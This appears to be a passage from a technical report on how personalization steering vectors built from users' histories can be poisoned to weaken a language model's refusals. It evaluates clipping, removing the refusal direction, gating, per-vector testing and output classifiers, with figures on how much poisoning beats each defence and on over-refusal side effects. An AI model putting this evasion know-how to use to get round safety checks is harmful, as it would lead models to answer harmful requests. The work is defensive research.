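Each entry in a history of n entries then contributes at most C/n to the average, so planted entries that make up a share e of the history contribute at most e · C.

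*PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) already uses clipping in steering, but to protect privacy. It aims to prevent a steering vector from revealing whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the data used to make it. The method clips and rescales each difference, averages the results and adds random noise. This gives differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one record can't change the probability of any result by more than a set amount. The method reduced performance only slightly on seven behaviours, in open models with up to 7 billion parameters.

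The same guarantee limits the effect of one poisoned entry, but the noise is too large for short histories. If a history has ten entries and each activation has 4,096 numbers, Goel and colleagues' formula would add noise about 18 times as long as the longest possible clipped vector at the privacy level they used. A service that only needs to protect against poisoning could clip the vectors without adding noise.

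The earlier example shows how much clipping might help. The user's clean vector has length 10, and the attacker wants a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with the anti-refusal direction. Suppose the service clips at 10 and every planted entry points entirely against refusal. With 10 percent corruption, the style part of the vector has length 9 and the anti-refusal part has length 1, so the cosine is 1/√(9² + 1²), or about 0.11, and the attack fails. With 30 percent, the cosine is 3/√(7² + 3²), or about 0.39, and the attack succeeds.

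Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that clipping doesn't shorten the clean vector. In Braun's measurements, individual differences were roughly two to four times as long as their average. A clip at 10 would then shorten the genuine entries too, reducing the clean vector's length to between 2.5 and 5. The table gives calculated cosines for these cases.

| Share of entries corrupted | Clean vector stays at 10 | Clean vector shrinks to 5 | Clean vector shrinks to 2.5 |
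|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Clipping removes the advantage of planting entries with unusually long differences. With clipping, an attacker who controls 1 percent of the entries can no longer reach the target, however long each planted difference is. This protection is much weaker in short histories, where each entry has more weight. Clipping doesn't help against planted differences of ordinary length, because it shortens them and the genuine ones by the same factor.

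A fixed limit is also unfair to people whose writing is far from neutral, such as those who write in dialect or terse fragments. A clip at 10 preserves 83 percent of a style vector's length if the user's differences are typically 12 long, but only 25 percent if they are typically 40 long. Raising the steering strength to compensate would also amplify any planted shift. Setting the limit at the median length of each user's own differences would be fairer. An attacker would need to control about half of the entries to push that median beyond the range of the genuine lengths.

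The other defences can also lose genuine information. Robust averaging may discard the few poems of someone who mostly writes reports. CAPTURE failed to follow 16.5 percent of genuine updates, mostly because the users had only hinted at the change, and the provenance filter failed to follow 25.9 percent. Services could reduce these errors by showing users the excluded entries and letting them restore the genuine ones, but users who had planted entries to get fewer refusals could then restore those too.

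## Which defences work on the vector, and is a limit on its length enough?

A limit on length isn't enough, because a poisoned vector can be as short as a clean one. A service can also remove the part of the vector that points against refusal, switch steering off for harmful requests, test each vector before using it, or check the model's answers with a separate classifier. None of these defences depends on who wrote the history, so they can also work against users who poison their own history. The experiments on these defences use vectors for traits, formats or refusal instead of real users' vectors, so they cover only the last step of the attack, from vector to behaviour.

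### What a length limit does

A length limit shortens any vector longer than some maximum B and keeps its direction. Steering with s at a positive strength α moves an activation along any direction u of norm 1 by α (s · u). The dot product can't exceed the length of s, so

|α (s · u)| ≤ α · ‖s‖ ≤ α · B

This cap applies to every direction, including undiscovered directions that affect refusal. It also rules out very long vectors, which can disrupt a model whichever way they point, as the experiments with random vectors showed.

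A vector can turn toward the anti-refusal direction without getting longer, so a limit on length can miss it. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, most of the eight poisoned vectors were about as long as their clean versions, and four were shorter. One was 1.78 times as long as its clean version, which was unusually short. But it was about as long as the other Llama vectors, so a single limit for all of them would have let it through too.

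Suppose a poisoned vector has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the anti-refusal direction, the highest average similarity in that study. Its anti-refusal part has length 5.9, and the rest, which carries the style, has length 8.1. To reduce the anti-refusal part to 1.0 only by limiting the vector's length, the service has to shrink the whole vector to length 1.7, which reduces the style part to 1.4. The table gives calculated values for other cosines.

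| Cosine with the anti-refusal direction | Anti-refusal part at length 10 | Length that reduces it to 1.0 | Share of the style part left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.22 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 0.59 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 17% |

The service can't tell from length which vectors are poisoned, so it would have to shorten everyone's.

A limit on how far a vector may move from its last approved version is more useful than a limit on its length. A move of length δ can change the push against refusal by at most α · δ. In the Llama lower-case example, poisoning raised the cosine from 0.01 to 0.48, a turn of at least 28 degrees. For a vector of length 10, this turn requires a move of at least 4.9, so a limit of 2 would prevent it in a single update.

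Genuine vectors also move when users add entries. If a user has n entries with average difference s, adding one with difference d changes the average by (d − s) / (n + 1). If s has length 10 and a typical difference has length 30, one new entry moves the vector by about 2.8 for a user with nine entries and by about 0.3 for a user with a hundred. A limit on this movement would block ordinary updates for new users. It could work for users with long histories if the service measures movement from the last version it checked, since many small moves could otherwise add up.

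### Removing the refusal component

If the service knows the refusal direction r̂, it can subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

s′ = s − (s · r̂) r̂

This is the same operation as ablation, but it acts on the vector instead of the model's activations. The result is at right angles to r̂, and in the example it keeps the whole style part, which has length 8.1. The service has to find r̂ only once for each model and layer, and each vector then needs little more than one dot product.

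Aidakhmetov and colleagues removed the refusal component from their poisoned vectors. Attack success fell by 9 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model and the advertised behaviour. On average, removal closed 82 percent of the gap between the poisoned and clean vectors, and in three of the eight cases attack success fell to the clean level or below. The share of harmless prompts that produced the advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 percentage points. Removal also had little effect on the clean vectors, which contained almost no refusal component.

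A service could reject any vector whose cosine with the anti-refusal direction is above a limit. To test this defence, the researchers reran the attack on Llama's lower-case vector and discarded every edit that pushed the cosine above the limit. With a limit of 0.10, attack success was 5.7 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the clean vector and 55 percent for the unrestricted attack. The restricted attack therefore achieved only 3 percent of the unrestricted attack's increase over the clean vector. With looser limits, up to 0.30, it achieved at most 9 percent.

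This evidence is weaker than it looks because the restricted attack still searched only for a higher cosine with the same refusal direction. The experiments with random vectors show that some vectors weaken refusals in other ways. A stronger test would let the attacker choose edits by how many harmful requests the model answers.

The Munich audit is less encouraging because removal reduced the trait vectors' effect on attack success by only 11 to 25 percent. For example, when Li and colleagues steered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen under prefix injection, attack success changed by an average of 20.6 points before removal and 17.4 afterwards. These averages use the size of each change regardless of direction, so they include vectors that made the model safer.

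### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), two members of the Munich group, later tried to find a better direction to remove. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, they learn a separate unit-length direction b for each steering vector v, subtract the part of v along b, and rescale the result to v's original length.

To choose b, they measure how much steering suppresses the words that usually begin a refusal. Let R be a small set of such tokens, including "cannot" and "sorry". For each of the first four tokens of an answer, they calculate

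D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t)), summed over the tokens t in R

where p is the probability the unsteered model gives a token and q is the probability the steered model gives it. D grows as steering makes refusal words less likely, and it can fall below zero if steering makes them more likely. The search minimizes the average of D over harmful requests, some of them with jailbreaks, subject to two limits. The repaired vector has to produce nearly the same output as the original on prompts that bring out the trait, and it must not make refusal words more likely on harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

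The search combines the three aims in one quantity:

safety loss + λ₁ · (change in the trait − allowed change) + λ₂ · (increase in false refusals − allowed increase)

Each λ rises while its limit is broken and falls while the limit is met. Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 50 percentage points, because without the limits the easiest way to make the model safe is to make it refuse almost everything.

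The tests covered vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. Each model received harmful requests in seven forms: plain, with one of three fixed jailbreak templates, or with one of three automated attacks that the search hadn't used. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The worst case is the highest rate for any combination of trait and attack.

| | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Worst case | Qwen2.5 14B, average | Worst case | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Worst case |
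|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vectors | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal component removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Plain removal closed only 13, 45 and 15 percent of the gap between the original vectors and no steering in the three models. The learned directions brought the average below the unsteered rate in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. The repaired vectors kept 88 percent of the trait's effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it in the other two.

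The results also show that a vector's length reveals little about its effect on attack success. Rescaling made each repaired vector exactly as long as the original, yet the average attack success rate in the smaller Qwen fell from 35.0 percent with the original vectors to 15.7 percent with the repaired ones.

In an extra test close to personalization, Li and Kasneci steered the smaller Qwen toward shorter answers, and average attack success rose by 8 points. It rose by 2 points for plain requests and 26 for one automated attack, but fell for another attack. This gives some support to the guess that a terse user's vector could weaken refusals. Removing a learned direction brought average attack success to 12 points below the unsteered rate and kept the answers just as short.

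The repair is less complete for some vectors than it is on average. At the highest strength tested, the repaired corrigibility vector still raised the success rate of prefix injection attacks on Llama by 12.5 points, compared with 47 points for the original vector. None of the vectors was poisoned, so it is unclear how well the method would work against an attacker who anticipated it.

### Why removal worked in one study and not in the others

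The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because Aidakhmetov and colleagues and Li and Kasneci both used Llama 3.1 8B. Jailbreaks don't explain it either, because in the Munich audit removal shrank the effect by only 6 to 25 percent even for plain harmful requests, the kind that Aidakhmetov and colleagues used.

The most likely explanation is how the vectors were made. The attacker chose edits that raised the cosine with one measured direction, and the defence then removed that direction. The trait vectors weakened refusals by accident, and much of their effect apparently came from other directions or from disruption in later layers. Differences in which layer was steered and when may also have contributed, since Aidakhmetov and colleagues steered only while the model read the request.

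Removal is therefore a good defence against an attacker who aims at the standard refusal direction. It would probably do less against someone who has no access to the weights and fills a history with compliant answers, because the resulting vector could also act along other directions. Removal takes so little computation that it is worth using anyway, but a service shouldn't assume that a vector is safe after it.

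Learned directions work better but take far more computation to find. Finding one took about 90 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for the two smaller models. For a million users, that would come to 1.5 million GPU-hours each time the service recomputed everyone's vectors. Li and Kasneci tried a shortcut, averaging the directions from their three traits and removing the average from a sycophancy vector. This reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for that vector brought attack success below the unsteered rate. Removing a shared direction takes as little computation as removing r̂, so it would be worth testing on real users' vectors.

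### Switching steering off for harmful requests

A vector can't weaken a refusal if the service doesn't apply it. The service could therefore put a gate in front of it:

h′ = h + g · α · s

where g is 0 if the request looks harmful and 1 otherwise. The gate has to read activations that the vector hasn't changed. StyleVector makes this easy, because it starts steering only after the model has read the request.

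Most published methods use gates the other way round, to add a refusal vector when a request looks harmful. Conditional activation steering compares a request's activation with a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and adds the refusal vector if the match passes a threshold.

AlphaSteer replaces the on-off decision with a matrix. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, add λ · Δh to each activation h, where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix that they build in two steps:

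1. They collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. A projection P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions, so Ph is close to zero for harmless prompts.
2. They fit a second matrix M so that M·P·h is close to the refusal vector for harmful prompts. The product M·P is Δ.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and every harmless one lies along (1, 0). P then turns a harmless activation such as (5, 0) into (0, 0), which adds nothing. It turns a harmful activation such as (3, 4) into (0, 4), and M maps that to the refusal vector.

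If the service combines this method with personalization by adding α · s before applying Δ, the matrix acts on h + α · s, which adds the term λ · α · Δs. That term should be zero for a harmless request, but it won't be if the user's vector has a component outside the harmless directions. The user's style could then trigger refusals, so the service would have to include steered activations when it builds P.

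*PatchBench* shows how well such methods separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones. It contains 400 harmful requests that particular open models had answered. Each request comes with 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours, which share either its structure or its alarming words. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models refused and of harmless neighbours that they didn't. AdaSteer, one of the methods, adjusts the push toward refusal according to where each request's activation lies.

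| Method | Harmful refused, average of four models | Harmless answered, average of four models | Harmful refused, Llama 4 Scout | Harmless answered, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4 | 98.4 | 18.0 | 98.6 |
| Refusal vector on every request | 90.2 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 94.5 |
| Conditional steering | 72.5 | 80.3 | 44.6 | 94.6 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 84.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | 79.7 | 74.8 |

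Conditional steering used the same refusal vector at the same strength as steering on every request, so the difference between their results roughly measures how often the gate failed to open when it should have. Conditional steering lost about 30 percent of the refusals that constant steering had added on the four smaller models, and about 40 percent on Llama 4 Scout. A gate with that miss rate would let a poisoned personalization vector act on many harmful requests. The rate could be lower in practice, because the source requests were all ones the model had already failed to recognize or refuse.

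False alarms matter less for a personalization gate than for a refusal gate, because the user still gets an ordinary answer, without the personal style, instead of a refusal. A service could therefore set its personalization gate to switch steering off even on weak evidence of poisoning.

Some of these losses do not show up on general tests. With conditional steering, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.07 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points in PatchBench, although Sheng and colleagues describe it as largely preserving a model's abilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength separately for each token and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models.

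Keeping a vector away from refusal on ordinary requests also doesn't guarantee that refusals will hold against jailbreaks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) used five steering methods to reduce false refusals in models with up to 8 billion parameters. One version also tried to protect genuine refusals. For example, one method makes the direction for false refusals perpendicular to the direction for true ones. The steered models still refused most plain harmful requests and kept their general abilities, but they became substantially easier to jailbreak, even in the protected version.

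Training the model to notice steering doesn't help either. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone has added a concept vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 percent of new concepts and raised no false alarms on unsteered inputs. Yet all five models tested on factual questions became easier to steer toward wrong answers, by 4 to 25 points. After fine-tuning, the best detector also complied with 23 percent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 percent. Operators of a personalization service already know that they are steering the model and need to know whether the vector is dangerous, which this training doesn't reveal.

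### Testing each vector before use

The most direct check is to load a user's vector, send the model a set of harmful requests, and compare its answers with those of the unsteered model. This measures the model's behaviour, so it doesn't matter which direction the vector uses to weaken refusals. A fixed vector also has no trigger, so it can't easily stay harmless during a test and become harmful later.

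The requests need to cover many subjects, because a vector can weaken refusals for one category of harm but not another. They also need to include jailbreaks. Li and Kasneci's self-awareness vector raised the attack success rate on the larger Qwen model by 2 points with plain requests and by 45 points under one of the automated attacks.

The computing time can be estimated from Aidakhmetov and colleagues' 350 evaluation runs, which used 100 prompts each and took about 8 GPU-hours on A100s, or 1.4 minutes per run. Even one such run would take several times as long as computing a user's StyleVector vector for headlines. The table extends this estimate to a service with a million users.

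| | 100 plain requests | 100 requests in each of seven forms |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time per vector | 1.4 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| GPU time to test every user once | 23,000 hours | 160,000 hours |
| GPUs needed to test everyone weekly | 140 | 950 |
| GPUs needed to test everyone daily | 950 | 6,700 |

This estimate is rough. The models in that study had 2 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models would raise the estimate, and software built to serve many requests at once would lower it. The estimate also leaves out the judge that reads the answers and the extra work of automated attacks, which rewrite a request many times.

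Testing a vector on a hundred requests would reveal one as harmful as the poisoned lower-case vector, but it couldn't reliably detect a rise in harmful answers from 4 to 8 percent. If each request had an independent 4 percent chance of a harmful answer, about 2 percent of harmless vectors would produce nine or more harmful answers by chance. With a million users, an alarm threshold of nine would therefore cause roughly 20,000 false alarms per round, each needing a longer test.

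The service can save most of the compute by not testing every update. It could calculate every vector's cosine with the refusal direction, which takes almost no compute, and run the full test only on vectors that point against refusal, vectors that have moved far since their last test, and a random sample of the rest. Users with long histories would rarely need a new test, since a single message hardly moves their average. New users, who are also the easiest to attack, would need tests most often.

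Retrieval makes testing much harder, because FleetPilot computes a new average for each query. If it retrieves 5 of 118 entries (K = 5), there are about 175 million possible averages, so the service can't test them all. Testing the stored vectors one by one isn't a safe substitute, because Korznikov and colleagues combined vectors with weak effects into one with a strong effect.

Simple geometric limits do carry over to averages. If no stored vector has an anti-refusal part longer than c, then no average of them does either, because

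(v₁ + … + v_K) · a / K = (v₁ · a + … + v_K · a) / K ≤ c

The same is true of a length limit. A service that retrieves vectors could limit the length of every stored vector and run behavioural tests on the averages that its users' queries produce most often.

### Checking the answers with another model

Unlike these defences, a classifier can check the finished answer instead of the vector. The steering vector changes the activations of the model that writes the answer. If the classifier is a separate model, the vector can't change the classifier's activations, whatever its length or direction. The service checks each answer once, so it doesn't have to test each vector or repeat the test when a user's vector changes.

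This protection is lost if the service saves money by using the steered model to check its own output, because the vector could weaken the check as well as the refusal. Style could also interfere indirectly, for example if an answer is in dialect or all lower case and the classifier was trained on standard English.

The steering studies didn't test a classifier as a defence, but they used language models to judge answers. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' three judges agreed with each other almost as often about answers produced with poisoned vectors as about the others, though high agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that all three share. On 202 answers, PatchBench's classifier, WildGuard, matched the majority of three human annotators 92.6 percent of the time about whether the model had refused, which is a simpler question than whether an answer is dangerous.

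Errors of a few percent are tolerable in an experiment, but in a product they cause many needless blocks because nearly all requests are harmless. A classifier that wrongly blocked 2 percent of harmless answers would block 20,000 in every million. The service could reduce the number of blocks by regenerating a flagged answer without the steering vector instead of refusing. If the unsteered answer passes the check, the user loses only the personal style. If a user's answers are repeatedly flagged with the vector but pass without it, the service also has a reason to test that vector.

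A classifier for harmful content wouldn't detect flattery or a preference for one company's products. To find those, a service could occasionally answer the same request with and without the vector and compare the answers, though personalization is meant to make them differ somewhat.
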